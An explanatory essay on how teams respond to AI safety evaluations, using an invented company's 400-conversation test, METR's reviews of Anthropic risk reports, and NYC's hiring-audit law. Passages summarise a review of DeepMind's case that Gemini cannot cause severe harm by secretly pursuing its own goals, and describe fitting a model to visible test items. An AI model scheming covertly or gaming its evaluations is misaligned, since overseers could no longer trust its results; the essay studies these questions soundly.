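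There is some evidence that people's results on a test affect their opinion of it, but even a biased team's rejection can be weak evidence that a test is flawed. Suppose 30 of 100 tests are flawed, and teams reject 90% of the flawed tests and 60% of the sound ones. These teams are badly biased, since they reject most sound tests. But they would reject 27 flawed tests and 42 sound ones, so 39% of the rejected tests would be flawed, compared with 30% of all tests.

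The answer changes if most flaws make a test too lenient. Suppose 20 of the 30 flawed tests are too lenient and teams reject only 10% of those, while they still reject 90% of the ten that are too harsh and 60% of the 70 sound ones. Now 11 of the 53 rejected tests (21%) are flawed, against 19 of the 47 accepted ones (40%). Approval would then be a stronger sign of a flaw than rejection, as the objection claims.

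So the dispute depends largely on whether flaws tend to raise or lower a system's score. Many of the flaws behind practitioners' doubts about validity probably make systems look safer than they are. Yu and colleagues warn that systems optimized for anticipated risks often remain vulnerable to unanticipated ones, which most benchmarks don't test for. They also found that only 34% of benchmarks specify which risks they leave out. But a scoring rule that marks good replies as unsafe makes a system look less safe than it is.

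A specific objection to an evaluation can be informative even where rejection in general is weak evidence of a flaw. The statement "this reply gave a helpline number and the test marked it unsafe" is true or false whoever makes it. In late 2026, Anthropic complained that refusal rates can mislead (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). A model that refuses every question about suicide could score well on a test of refusals while failing to support anyone or direct them to human help.

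That objection is convenient for Anthropic. In a reply reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei says that competitors compete with the company by advertising more permissive models for biology. But the objection is also correct, and readers can see why without trusting Anthropic.

People who write tests have interests too. Leicht thinks attention from the media and founders pushes evaluation organizations towards dramatic findings, and notes that some of their funders also finance policy groups that want evaluations written into law. At the invented company, the staff who wrote the 400 conversations would probably dislike learning that half the labels are wrong. Neither they nor the product teams should make the final judgment on whether the test is sound.

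### Do people judge a test by their score?

Psychologists have studied whether people think less of a test after doing badly, mainly because employers worry about how job applicants react. Chan, Schmitt and colleagues (1998), in *Understanding Pretest and Posttest Reactions to Cognitive Ability and Personality Tests*, studied 197 undergraduates rather than real applicants. They recorded reactions before and after the tests, then fitted structural equation models, which estimate several linked effects at once.

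On the cognitive ability test, students' performance affected their later reactions even after the researchers controlled for their earlier reactions. On the personality test, students' general belief in tests affected their reactions, but neither the belief nor the reactions were related to their conscientiousness scores. The results may differ because people can often tell when they are struggling with a reasoning problem, whereas a personality questionnaire has no wrong answers.

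In *Reactions to Cognitive Ability Tests*, Chan, Schmitt and colleagues (1997) gave undergraduates two parallel versions of an ability test and a questionnaire about their reactions. Black and White students differed in how valid they thought the test looked, and the researchers concluded that differences in performance might explain this difference in opinion. But opinions also affected performance. Students who thought the test looked valid were more motivated, and more motivated students did better on the second version, even after the researchers controlled for race and performance on the first.

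Similarly, a team at the invented company that thinks the 400 conversations are irrelevant may not write instructions for handling distressed users, and its assistant may then fail. Anyone who asked the team to rate the test only afterwards would probably blame the low rating on the failure, although the team's low opinion came first.

The size of these effects may not carry over to engineers. The students had no job at stake, and people may react more strongly when they do. But the students took the tests themselves, whereas an engineer watches an assistant take one and can read exactly what it got wrong. The researchers also did not decide at random who would do badly, so some students with low scores may have had good reasons to find the questions unclear.

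### Comparing ratings before and after

The company can look for the same effect in its own teams by collecting ratings before anyone knows the results. Suppose all the engineers rate how appropriate the test is for their product, then rate it again a week after the results arrive. Each engineer uses a code, so that somebody outside the safety staff can match the two ratings without revealing names. Three teams pass and three fail, with these invented averages:

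| Teams | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 3.9 | 4.0 | +0.1 |
| Failed | 3.9 | 2.8 | −1.1 |

Difference in change = −1.1 − 0.1 = −1.2 points

Subtracting the change among the teams that passed removes the effect of anything that influenced everyone equally, such as a confusing new results page. The equal starting points show that the failing teams didn't have a lower opinion of the test at the start.

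A gap of 1.2 points is large on a five-point scale, but it comes from only six teams. Engineers on the same team share a result and talk to each other, so 40 of them provide much less evidence than 40 independent people would. One angry manager could account for a good part of the drop.

Even if failing the test did cause the drop, that wouldn't prove bias, because teams that fail also examine the test more closely. They will probably read every reply that counted against them, and may find several that were good. An unbiased engineer who found these errors should rate the test lower. Teams that pass have little reason to read the conversations, so in that case their 4.0 would be the less informed rating.

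The comparison would be fairer if every team read the same 20 conversations, with their verdicts, before giving the second rating. If ratings then fall among the passing teams too, the problem is probably in the conversations. If they fall only among the failing teams, resentment becomes a more likely explanation, though those teams will also have spent longer on their own results, which could also lower their ratings.

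The company could get a clearer answer from an experiment. It could recruit engineers who work on none of the six products, show them all the same conversations, and randomly assign half to imagine that their own assistant had passed and half that it had failed. Any reliable difference between the two groups' ratings would have to come from the imagined result. *The Relationships Between the Perceived Job Relatedness of Selection Tests* (Sacco, 1999) used similar logic, with two versions of one cognitive test designed to differ in how relevant to a job they looked. But an imagined failure hurts less than a real one, so the company's experiment could underestimate the bias.

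Comparing the questionnaire's scales also helps. An engineer who has just lost a launch date may like the test less without thinking it fits the product any worse. If acceptability fell to 2.8 while appropriateness stayed at 3.9, the result would look unwelcome rather than wrong.

### Checking the replies that failed

The ratings can't show whether the failing teams have found real defects in the test, so someone has to check the replies themselves. Suppose the scoring rule has flagged 140 replies from the failing teams as unsafe over several runs, and the teams say many of them were safe. The company picks 50 of the 140 at random and mixes them with 50 that the rule marked as safe. Two clinicians who work on neither the test nor the products then label all 100. They don't see the team, the original verdict or the objection, and they get the same fee whatever they find.

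If the clinicians consider only 5 of the 50 flagged replies safe, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 22%. If they consider 25 safe, the estimate is 50%, with an interval of about 36% to 64%. The company allows at most four unsafe replies in 400, so these two findings have very different consequences:

| Assistant's original count | Expected count if 5 of 50 are wrong | Expected count if 25 of 50 are wrong |
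|---|---|---|
| 7 unsafe replies | About 6: still fails | 3 or 4: passes |
| 11 unsafe replies | About 10: still fails | 5 or 6: still fails |

Five labelling errors are too few to explain much of the fall in ratings, and both failures still count. The teams might still be right if their complaint is that the scripts don't resemble what teenagers type. Clinicians can't tell that from checking labels, so it would need a separate check against real conversations.

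With 25 errors, the failing teams were right about the labels, whatever their motives. The company should correct the scoring rule before it uses the test to delay anything else. But the assistant with 11 flagged replies would probably still fail, so its team would be wrong to use the defect as a reason to dismiss the result.

Half the flags could be wrong even though the scoring rule agreed well with clinicians in earlier checks. If the rule flags 11 of 400 replies and about half of those flags are wrong, it still agrees with the clinicians on nearly 99% of all replies, provided it misses nothing. Most replies are safe, so agreement on those hides the high error rate among the few flagged replies, on which the launch decision depends.

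The company should decide before the review which error rates would lead it to keep, correct or suspend the test. Otherwise people will argue about whether 14 errors is a lot once they know whom that number helps. For an assistant close to the limit, reviewers can check every flagged reply, since there are so few. Reviewers may disagree, as mental health experts often do, so the company also has to decide in advance how to count split verdicts.

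### Naming the defect and its repair

An objection to a test is easier to judge if the person making it has to say what is wrong and what would fix it. "It isn't realistic" could be said of any test, but safety staff can check a claim that the teenagers in 60 of the scripts write in full paragraphs and should send short messages instead. If the staff rewrite those scripts and the assistant still fails, the objection doesn't explain the failure, and each new objection the team then raises deserves a little more suspicion.

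This approach can help with what Leicht calls the "rabbit-duck problem", in which people see the same result as alarming or as staged, depending on how worried they already were. When a model misbehaves after researchers prompt it to, sceptics reply that it only did what they asked. Leicht suggests giving more prominence to tests of how models tend to behave, which are harder to dismiss this way. A sceptic who accepts that change has made a useful objection, but one who also rejects every possible replacement probably doesn't object to the method.

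When an objection is specific, other people can also find mistakes in it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outsiders spent about one day a week for three months examining Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. Google DeepMind had assumed that a model would need the stealth of a top human to cause such harm. The reviewers objected that people have done enormous damage without stealth. They cited a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, and a bad code release at the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012.

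The CrowdStrike example is a reasonable challenge to the assumption, though an accident differs from sabotage that somebody is trying to prevent. The Knight Capital example is weaker because the reviewers define severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital lost less than half the $1 billion threshold. Readers can check this only because the reviewers gave a definition and named their cases. The reviewers also criticized Google DeepMind for not defining severe harm in its paper, which it could fix by adding a definition.

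Requiring people to propose a repair when they object can exclude valid complaints, because some people notice a problem before they can explain it. A support worker may sense that the scripts are wrong without knowing how to rewrite them. The company can record a vague complaint and assign somebody to investigate it, as long as the complaint alone doesn't overturn a result. It should also ask teams that passed to name at least one defect, or it will hear only about flaws that make the test too harsh.

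### When everyone likes a test that flatters them

Teams seldom complain about a test that is too easy. In the invented survey, the teams that passed raised their ratings slightly, and nobody would normally investigate a rating of 4.0. But if the test misses dangerous replies, those teams are giving good ratings to a test whose flaw will eventually hurt their users.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues used ordinary benchmarks of skills such as reasoning to give each model a general capability score, then found that results on many safety benchmarks closely followed that score. A developer could therefore train a more capable model, watch its safety scores rise and present this as progress on safety, which the researchers called "safetywashing". They wanted safety benchmarks to measure things that capability alone doesn't improve.

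A safety score can be accurate even if it correlates highly with capability. A more capable model may give fewer wrong answers about medicine, and patients benefit whatever the reason. But the score then provides little evidence of whether the developer did anything to make the model safer, and it may not measure dangers that grow with capability.

Desai and colleagues' 2026 study, which links BBQ scores to reasoning benchmarks, suggests that the problem persists. Yu and colleagues add that fixed metrics give developers an incentive to optimize the number, and that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm. Such a test suits symbolic use because a developer can expect a good result before running it.

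The other 50 replies the clinicians read, which the scoring rule marked as safe, partly check whether the test is too lenient. If the clinicians find even a few dangerous ones, it is. Finding none would be only weak evidence that it isn't, because zero in 50 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of almost 6%. Among the roughly 390 replies marked safe, that could mean more than 20 missed dangerous replies, when the limit is four. The clinicians would have to read about 300 such replies without finding a dangerous one to bring the upper bound on the error rate down to 1%.

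An easier check is to test an assistant that ought to fail. The safety staff could remove one assistant's safety instructions, tell it to agree with whatever the user says, and confirm by hand that it gives dangerous advice. If that assistant passes, the test is too lenient, however much the teams like it. If the assistant fails, the staff know only that the test catches crude problems, so they should also try versions with subtler faults.

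### Accepting a conclusion but not the evidence

A reviewer can agree that a system is safe and still think the evidence doesn't show it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its assessment of the risk of misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developers didn't intend, on eight main claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low.

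METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell well short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

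The reason for agreeing affects how long the conclusion will hold. If the risk is low only because current models can't do enough damage, a more capable model could change that within months. A member of the invented company's release committee might likewise agree that the spreadsheet helper is safe because distressed users never reach it, but think that its score on the 400 conversations doesn't show that it is safe. A form whose only question was whether members accepted the result would record this as approval of the test.

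The October review had limited independence. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part. The company made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review. That is to Anthropic's credit, but outsiders can't learn much about how Anthropic would use its veto from a review it didn't block.

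METR (2026) had reached a similar split verdict on an earlier report, in a review published in May of Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the framing poor and the answer options too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. It recommended fixing the sample size, framing and answer options, and adding other sources of evidence.

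METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR named the defects, proposed repairs and judged the conclusion separately, as the invented company should ask its engineers to do.

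In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

Anthropic's response to METR's work that month is some evidence that developers don't always reject bad news. An analysis METR published alongside the review found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions made METR's work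 harder for others to check. However, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors may have welcomed the news that its research was speeding up.

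## Changing an evaluation so that teams can use it

Safety staff can try to fix the problem when a team has a fair objection to a safety test or an outside obstacle stops the team from running it. The fix has to match the cause, and some fixes have much better evidence behind them than others.

| Why the team doesn't use the test | Change to try | Evidence for the change |
|---|---|---|
| The conversations seem irrelevant | Add conversations from the team's own setting | Advice, with indirect support from medicine |
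| Nobody knows what the score means | Publish typical scores and a limit | Trials in medicine, with mixed results |
| The result suggests no response | Group failures by likely fix | One small randomized trial, and mixed results elsewhere |
| Contracts or licences forbid it | Provide a version that runs locally | Advice only |
| The result arrives too late | Add a quick first stage | One software company's experience |

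Much of this evidence comes from "audit and feedback" in medicine, in which someone compares a clinician's work with a standard and tells the clinician the result. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* (2026), a review of 292 randomized studies, found that feedback increased the share of cases in which clinicians followed the desired practice by an average of 6.2 percentage points. The effect varied widely, so the reviewers also looked at which kinds of feedback went with larger improvements. Those comparisons are less reliable, because studies that gave different feedback often differed in other ways too. Clinicians do different work from AI developers, but both receive a score and have to decide whether to act on it.

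### Relevance and readable scores

If a team finds the scripts irrelevant, the safety staff can write new ones about the team's own product. Holmes and colleagues suggest starting with what people in that setting already worry about. In their example, a rail operator is considering software that ranks job applicants. Its staff ask whether the tool saves time or creates rework, so productivity is one of the things to measure. The invented company's hospital team might ask whether its assistant tells a patient who mentions an overdose to call a nurse. Holmes and colleagues illustrate their process but don't test whether it makes people more likely to use an evaluation.

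Medical evidence partly supports this advice. Cochrane found larger effects when feedback covered a clinician's own work rather than the whole team's. *Audit and group feedback in nursing home physician groups* analysed recordings of 15 meetings about antibiotic prescribing and found that doctors doubted the data when they didn't recognize their own practice in it. But groups responded more positively when they were among the best performers, so familiar scripts may not convince a team whose assistant fails the test.

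When nobody can interpret an instrument's scores, Harvey and colleagues recommend publishing the range of scores it gives on known datasets and explaining what a score of, for example, 0.3 means compared with 0.8. To make it immediately clear to a product manager that 11 unsafe replies is a bad result, the invented company could report that the middle half of earlier versions gave between two and seven, the best gave none, and the limit is four.

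The effect of feedback seems to depend on the comparison it uses. Cochrane found larger effects when feedback compared clinicians with top performers or a benchmark, but no significant effect when it compared them with the average of their peers. Comparing an assistant with the average could also falsely reassure a team, since all six assistants might be unsafe.

Even a clear comparison may not be enough to make teams act. In *Impact of provider feedback on quality improvement in rehabilitation services*, institutions received their own results alongside benchmarks but did not significantly improve where they had the most room to do so. The study cites earlier research in which health professionals thought their results were already good enough, didn't consider the measure important, or saw no feasible way to improve. Publishing a limit addresses only the first objection, by showing teams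 whether their results are good enough.

### Results that point to a fix

*Impact of audit and feedback with action implementation toolbox* (Roos-Blom, Gude and colleagues, 2019) provides the most direct evidence for telling people what they could do about a bad result. The researchers gave 21 Dutch intensive care units a dashboard showing how well each managed patients' pain. Ten units, chosen at random, also got a list of likely barriers with suggested actions and materials, while the other 11 got an empty planning form. Over six months, the share of patient shifts with adequate pain management rose by 14.8 percentage points in the units with the list and by 4.8 points in the others (p = 0.049).

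That difference probably overstates the benefit. The units with the list started at about 60% and the others at 69%, and both groups finished at about 74%. The analysis adjusted for the starting levels, but units with more room to improve may improve faster, as Cochrane found across its studies. Staff measured pain more often, but patients' pain scores did not significantly improve. An AI company could likewise overstate the benefit of an evaluation if it counted its teams' fixes without checking whether their assistants gave fewer unsafe replies.

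*Facilitating action planning within audit and feedback interventions* notes that an earlier Cochrane review suggested a benefit from action plans, which some studies failed to reproduce. The 2026 review still links action plans with larger effects, so they are worth trying, but a company can't be sure they will work.

Suppose the invented company's companion app gives 11 unsafe replies. In six, the assistant has lost track of an earlier mention of suicide. In three, it agrees with a harmful plan, and in two it gives an outdated helpline number. The product team can correct the number in minutes, and it can also change how the assistant remembers long conversations. Fixing the three replies that agree with a harmful plan may require the training engineers. These groups are guesses about causes, so the staff should test each fix on new conversations of the same kind. If the assistant still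 gives unsafe replies, the guess was probably wrong.

### Local versions and faster results

Harvey and colleagues suggest that designers build instruments from separate parts and let teams modify them. A team with confidential data could then run everything on its own servers, and a team that can't use a dataset because of its license could replace it. The hospital team, for example, would need a copy of the scoring model on a server that its contracts allow. Harvey and colleagues' interviews show that these obstacles exist, but the researchers didn't test whether removing them increases use.

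The evidence that faster results help is more striking. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* describes a program that looks for bugs in code without running it. At first the program checked the company's whole Android codebase every night, and its developers assigned 20 to 30 of the reported bugs to engineers, who fixed almost none. The developers then had the program comment on each code change while engineers were still reviewing it. The share of reported bugs that engineers fixed rose to over 70%, even though the analysis and its rate of false alarms were the same.

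The reports differed in scope as well as speed. The overnight reports covered the whole codebase, whereas the later ones covered mainly bugs that an engineer had just introduced. Engineers said that returning to old work takes effort and that a bug in unfamiliar code may have nothing to do with their work. The comparison therefore supports giving people prompt results about their own changes, but it doesn't show how much promptness matters by itself.

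The invented company could run 60 randomly chosen conversations whenever a team changes its assistant's instructions, and return the results within 15 minutes. If an assistant gives unsafe advice in 3% of conversations, there is an 84% chance that at least one of the 60 will include it. If the rate is 1%, the chance is 45%. The company can therefore use the quick test to send an assistant back for repairs, but it still needs the full test before it approves a release.

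More frequent results may have less effect on teams. The Cochrane review found smaller effects in studies that gave feedback repeatedly, contrary to its reviewers' expectations. One option is for the quick stage to report only new kinds of failure, much as Facebook's program by default reports only bugs that a change introduces.

### Asking while the answer can still change something

Some of these problems are easier to prevent than to fix. Agana and colleagues describe social validity as an "interactive process", in which the people who provide an intervention and those who receive it influence each other as they choose its goals, adapt its methods and judge its results. Survey answers have to be able to change the intervention, so repeating a survey is not enough by itself.

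They checked how often that happened in their 165 behavioural studies, 160 of which came from an earlier review. Some studies asked for opinions at more than one point.

| When researchers asked | Studies | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 36 | Most common |
| During it | 24 | Second most common |
| After it | 123 | None |
| Unclear | 34 | None |

Researchers therefore adjusted the intervention in at most 60 of the 165 studies (36%). The true number is probably lower, because in some studies they may have asked people both before and during the intervention, and they had no reason to change it if people were already satisfied.

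The timing also affected what researchers changed. They adjusted goals, procedures and outcomes about equally often in response to opinions collected before an intervention, but only procedures in response to opinions collected during one. In one study, parents rated the importance of self-care skills before their autistic children started learning them, and the researchers gave priority to skills such as washing hands. In another, a mother was distressed by her baby's crying during exercises on his stomach. The researchers suggested a distraction, such as checking her email, and she later said she tolerated the crying better.

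Asking for opinions early looks especially effective partly because Agana and colleagues count opinions that shaped the original design as adjustments, and only opinions collected beforehand can shape it. Researchers may also have made later changes without reporting them, and all the studies came from one journal.

If people are dissatisfied with an intervention, Agana and colleagues advise first checking whether those people have understood it. If the complaint remains, researchers can change secondary features, such as timing or setting, while keeping the parts that make the intervention work. They should then ask again whether people are satisfied and record what they changed. Agana and colleagues acknowledge that specific rules about when to adjust have no empirical basis, and that frequent surveys tire people.

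Facebook's developers had a similar experience with a tool they were building to prove that code was free of data races, a type of bug that can occur when parts of a program run at the same time. They planned to launch it in a year, but engineers who were about to rewrite part of the Android app needed help sooner. The developers released a simpler, faster version and gave up on proving that no such bugs remained. A company that shortens a safety test also gives up some assurance, and it can estimate how much for the 400 conversations.

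### The cost of cutting 400 conversations to 30

The start-up employee who told Harvey and colleagues about "the 30 cases that should not fail" had a reasonable aim, but 30 conversations can't do the same job as 400. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates how a test's reliability changes with its length:

New reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here *r* is the original reliability and *k* is the new length divided by the old. For the invented company, *r* is 0.95 and *k* is 30 ÷ 400 = 0.075:

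0.075 × 0.95 / (1 − 0.925 × 0.95) = 0.59

If scores follow a bell curve, two runs of the full test would rank a random pair of model versions in the same order about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for two runs of the short test and 50% by chance. To keep reliability at 0.80, the company would need about 85 conversations.

The formula assumes that the conversations are parallel, meaning that each measures the same thing equally well and that their random errors are unrelated. Real scripts differ, so 30 that distinguish especially well between good and bad assistants could have a reliability above 0.59, while 30 that almost every assistant passes could have a lower one. The formula also assumes that the versions vary in quality as much as those that produced the original 0.95. If the versions are all about equally safe, both tests will rank them less consistently.

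A short test also says less about how often an assistant fails. If an assistant passes all *n* randomly chosen conversations, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is:

Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This gives 9.5% for 30 conversations and 0.75% for 400. Both figures assume that the conversations are an independent random sample of real ones, which invented scripts are not, and that the scoring rule misses no unsafe replies.

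An assistant that gives unsafe advice in 2% of conversations, twice the company's limit of 1%, would have a 55% chance of completing 30 conversations without a failure. In the full test, it would have only about a 10% chance of staying within the limit of four unsafe replies.

The start-up may not have wanted an estimate. The employee's full phrase was "the 30 cases that should not fail if we change anything". Software engineers call this a regression test, because it checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. People choose such cases by hand because a failure would be especially serious or has happened before. One failure can justify stopping a release, but 30 passes are almost no evidence of the failure rate on other conversations, because the cases aren't a random sample and the team can prepare for each one.

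A language model may respond differently to the same input, whereas ordinary software usually gives the same output every time. If an assistant fails a case 10% of the time, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem. Thirty runs have a 96% chance of catching it, but running all 30 must-pass cases that many times takes 900 conversations, more than the 400 in the full test. The invented company should use the must-pass set alongside the full test, with extra runs for the most dangerous cases.

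### Which changes need fresh validation

Harvey and colleagues advise checking validity and reliability again whenever someone uses an instrument in a new context. They also want designers to explain how each modification might affect the results. The amount of work depends on what has changed:

| Change | What to check |
|---|---|
| New results page or earlier delivery | The verdicts are still identical |
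| Failures grouped by likely fix | Two people put the same failures in the same groups |
| Different scoring model, such as a local one | It agrees with clinicians, especially about replies it marks as unsafe |
| Fewer conversations | Reliability is still adequate, and no type of danger has dropped out |
| Rewritten or local conversations | They resemble real ones, and clinicians agree on which replies are safe |
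| Translation | Scripts and scoring both work in the new language |

A new limit does not change the scores, but the company should estimate how many safe assistants it would delay and how many unsafe ones it would let through.

Evidence for an evaluation doesn't automatically apply to a shortened version, even if the cut is modest. Agana and colleagues describe researchers who shortened a scale of treatment acceptability from 15 questions to 11. The original was highly reliable, but the researchers warned that nobody had tested the shorter version and that readers should be cautious about its results.

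The simplest check is to run the old and new versions on the same assistants, including one that the staff have deliberately made unsafe. The staff should compare individual verdicts as well as totals. Suppose the original scoring model flags 12 replies and the hospital's local copy flags 11, but only six replies appear on both lists. The totals are close, but the two models' verdicts differ on 11 of the 17 replies that at least one of them flagged.

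### Keeping a common core

If every team adapts the test to its own product, the company can no longer compare the teams' results. Harvey and colleagues recognize this trade-off. They warn that making an instrument more specific to one use may make it harder to adapt to others.

The invented company could have all six teams run the same 300 conversations with the same scoring rule, and let each add 100 from its own setting. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the shared part would have a reliability of about 0.93. The company should report the two parts separately:

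| Assistant | Unsafe replies in the 300 shared conversations | Unsafe replies in the 100 local ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Hospital assistant | 6 | 1 | 7 |

The companion app and the hospital assistant did equally well on the conversations they share, although the totals make the companion app look twice as dangerous. The companion team may have written harder scripts, or its assistant may be worse at talking to teenagers. To find out, the staff could run both assistants on both local sets. If both do badly on the companion team's scripts, those scripts are probably harder. Either way, the company would need to fix the nine unsafe replies, because teenagers will use the app.

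The core will need updating too. Li and colleagues call for shared standards on when to revise or retire a benchmark, such as when nearly every model passes or real users' messages no longer resemble the test. When the company replaces part of the core, it should run the old and new versions side by side for at least one release. Otherwise, a fall from 11 unsafe replies to 5 could mean either that the assistant has improved or that the new scripts are easier.

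### What the tested team shouldn't control

Teams can reasonably negotiate when the test runs, how results are presented and which local situations it covers. But they have an interest in passing, so they shouldn't control what determines whether they pass, including the hidden conversations, the limit, the scoring rule, the number of reruns and the definition of an eligible release.

Keeping the test conversations hidden prevents a team from preparing for the exact questions. Public benchmarks lose value when models train on their prompts, and a team that has seen its company's internal test scripts could write instructions to fit them.

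The staff can check for this by hiding a random 100 of the 300 shared conversations. Suppose an assistant gives one unsafe reply in the 200 visible conversations and six in the 100 hidden ones. If the team hadn't fitted its assistant to the visible conversations, the chance of at least six of the seven failures falling in the hidden ones would be less than 1%.

But engineers need to see failures to fix them. The staff could describe each type of failure and provide similar examples, or release the failed conversations after the decision and replace them with new ones. With a local version, anyone who controls the hospital's server might be able to read the hidden scripts. The safety staff would have to run the hidden part themselves, or accept that the hospital team may have seen it and give its score less weight.

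Local conversations need similar protection, because a team that writes its own could choose easy ones. The companion team could suggest 200 situations, and the safety staff could choose 100 of them and write the final scripts. The staff should also add dangers that the team left out.

Before the release committee sets the limit, teams can still provide evidence, such as how often a stricter limit would delay a safe assistant. If someone later finds a specific defect in the test, the committee should apply the correction to every team, including those that passed.

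## What happens when use is required by law

A government can require companies to run a safety test even if their teams don't want to. The main argument for doing so is that companies often have little incentive to act on a test voluntarily. *Under the radar* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024) draws on conversations with 16 experts from AI companies, evaluation firms, universities and civil society, who reported that evaluations may not always change company practice or release decisions. The institute concluded that only regulation could fix this, including powers to block releases that look unsafe. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own alignment tests, so "only" is too strong, but one such decision doesn't show that companies will usually do the same.

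The argument against compulsion is that a law can make people run a test without making them care about the result. Most of the clinicians who had to give their patients progress measures, for example, never used the scores. Compulsion may also make a test less acceptable, because people tend to resent losing control over their own work. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want independent experts to check AI companies' safety claims using confidential information, but warn that without high standards such audits could become "a checkbox exercise".

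### New York City's hiring law

Some of the best evidence comes from New York City, which in July 2023 became the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Its Local Law 144 covers software that scores or selects people for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for differences by race and sex, post the results on its website and notify applicants. The auditor calculates:

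Impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the most selected group's rate

If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. But the city's law sets no minimum ratio, and an employer that gets a bad result doesn't have to fix the tool or stop using it.

In autumn 2023, 155 students searched for these audits as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that of 391 employers, 18 had posted audit reports, 13 had posted notices to applicants, and 11 had posted both.

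The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, or might have decided that its tool was exempt. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have decided to keep a finished audit private. It might also have notified applicants by email or post, or put the documents where the students couldn't find them. Only some of these would be violations, but an outsider sees only that the report is missing. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

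Employers have a lot of freedom to decide that they are exempt. The law applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different obligations, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

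An employer may also risk less by breaking the law than by publishing a bad result. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, but a low impact ratio could become evidence in a more expensive discrimination case. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but auditors told researchers that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This suggests that employers mainly publish good results, although it rests partly on the auditors' impressions rather than a measured rate.

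### What the audits contained

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 auditors and other experts. A common problem was that the law applies to employers, while software vendors often control the data, so auditors had to negotiate for access. Auditors also had considerable freedom to choose which data to use, and one said it would be easy to pick rows that gave "stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on applicants' sex and assumed that half were women.

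Some clients reacted to bad results much as a product team might, by insisting they must have sent the wrong data. But one auditor said the law had also made clients think about how they use AI, and several saw it as an incentive to adopt better practices. Some auditors sell advice on such practices, so they have an interest in seeing the law this way. Stronger evidence of an effect is that one employer told Wright and colleagues it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York. Nobody knows, though, whether the people who replaced the software were less biased.

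In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Many didn't follow the required procedure. The law requires the date when the employer first used the tool, but the researchers couldn't find it in 86% of audits. In 54%, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the law's definition because no group can have a higher rate than the most selected one.

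Even an audit that follows the rules can be uninformative. If an employer has too little real data, the law lets the auditor use test data instead, and some auditors used randomly generated scores, which can't show how the tool treats real applicants. An employer can also post an audit that pools data from many employers and includes very little of its own.

Missing information about applicants' race or sex is a more common problem, affecting 83% of audits. Suppose that 20 more people applied in the earlier example without stating their sex. If all 20 were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 120, or 33%, and their impact ratio would be 0.67. If all 20 women advanced, the ratio would be 1. Gerchick and colleagues made similar calculations for the real audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing information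 belonged to one group, which is unlikely. When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

About 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8, while the earlier study had only nine low ratios out of 386. The two figures may be consistent, because the 386 ratios came from only 13 reports and the nine low ones could have been spread over most of them. Later audits may also have had worse results.

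### The official review of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes its conclusion that enforcement was "ineffective". According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff checked 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the city's agency had found one.

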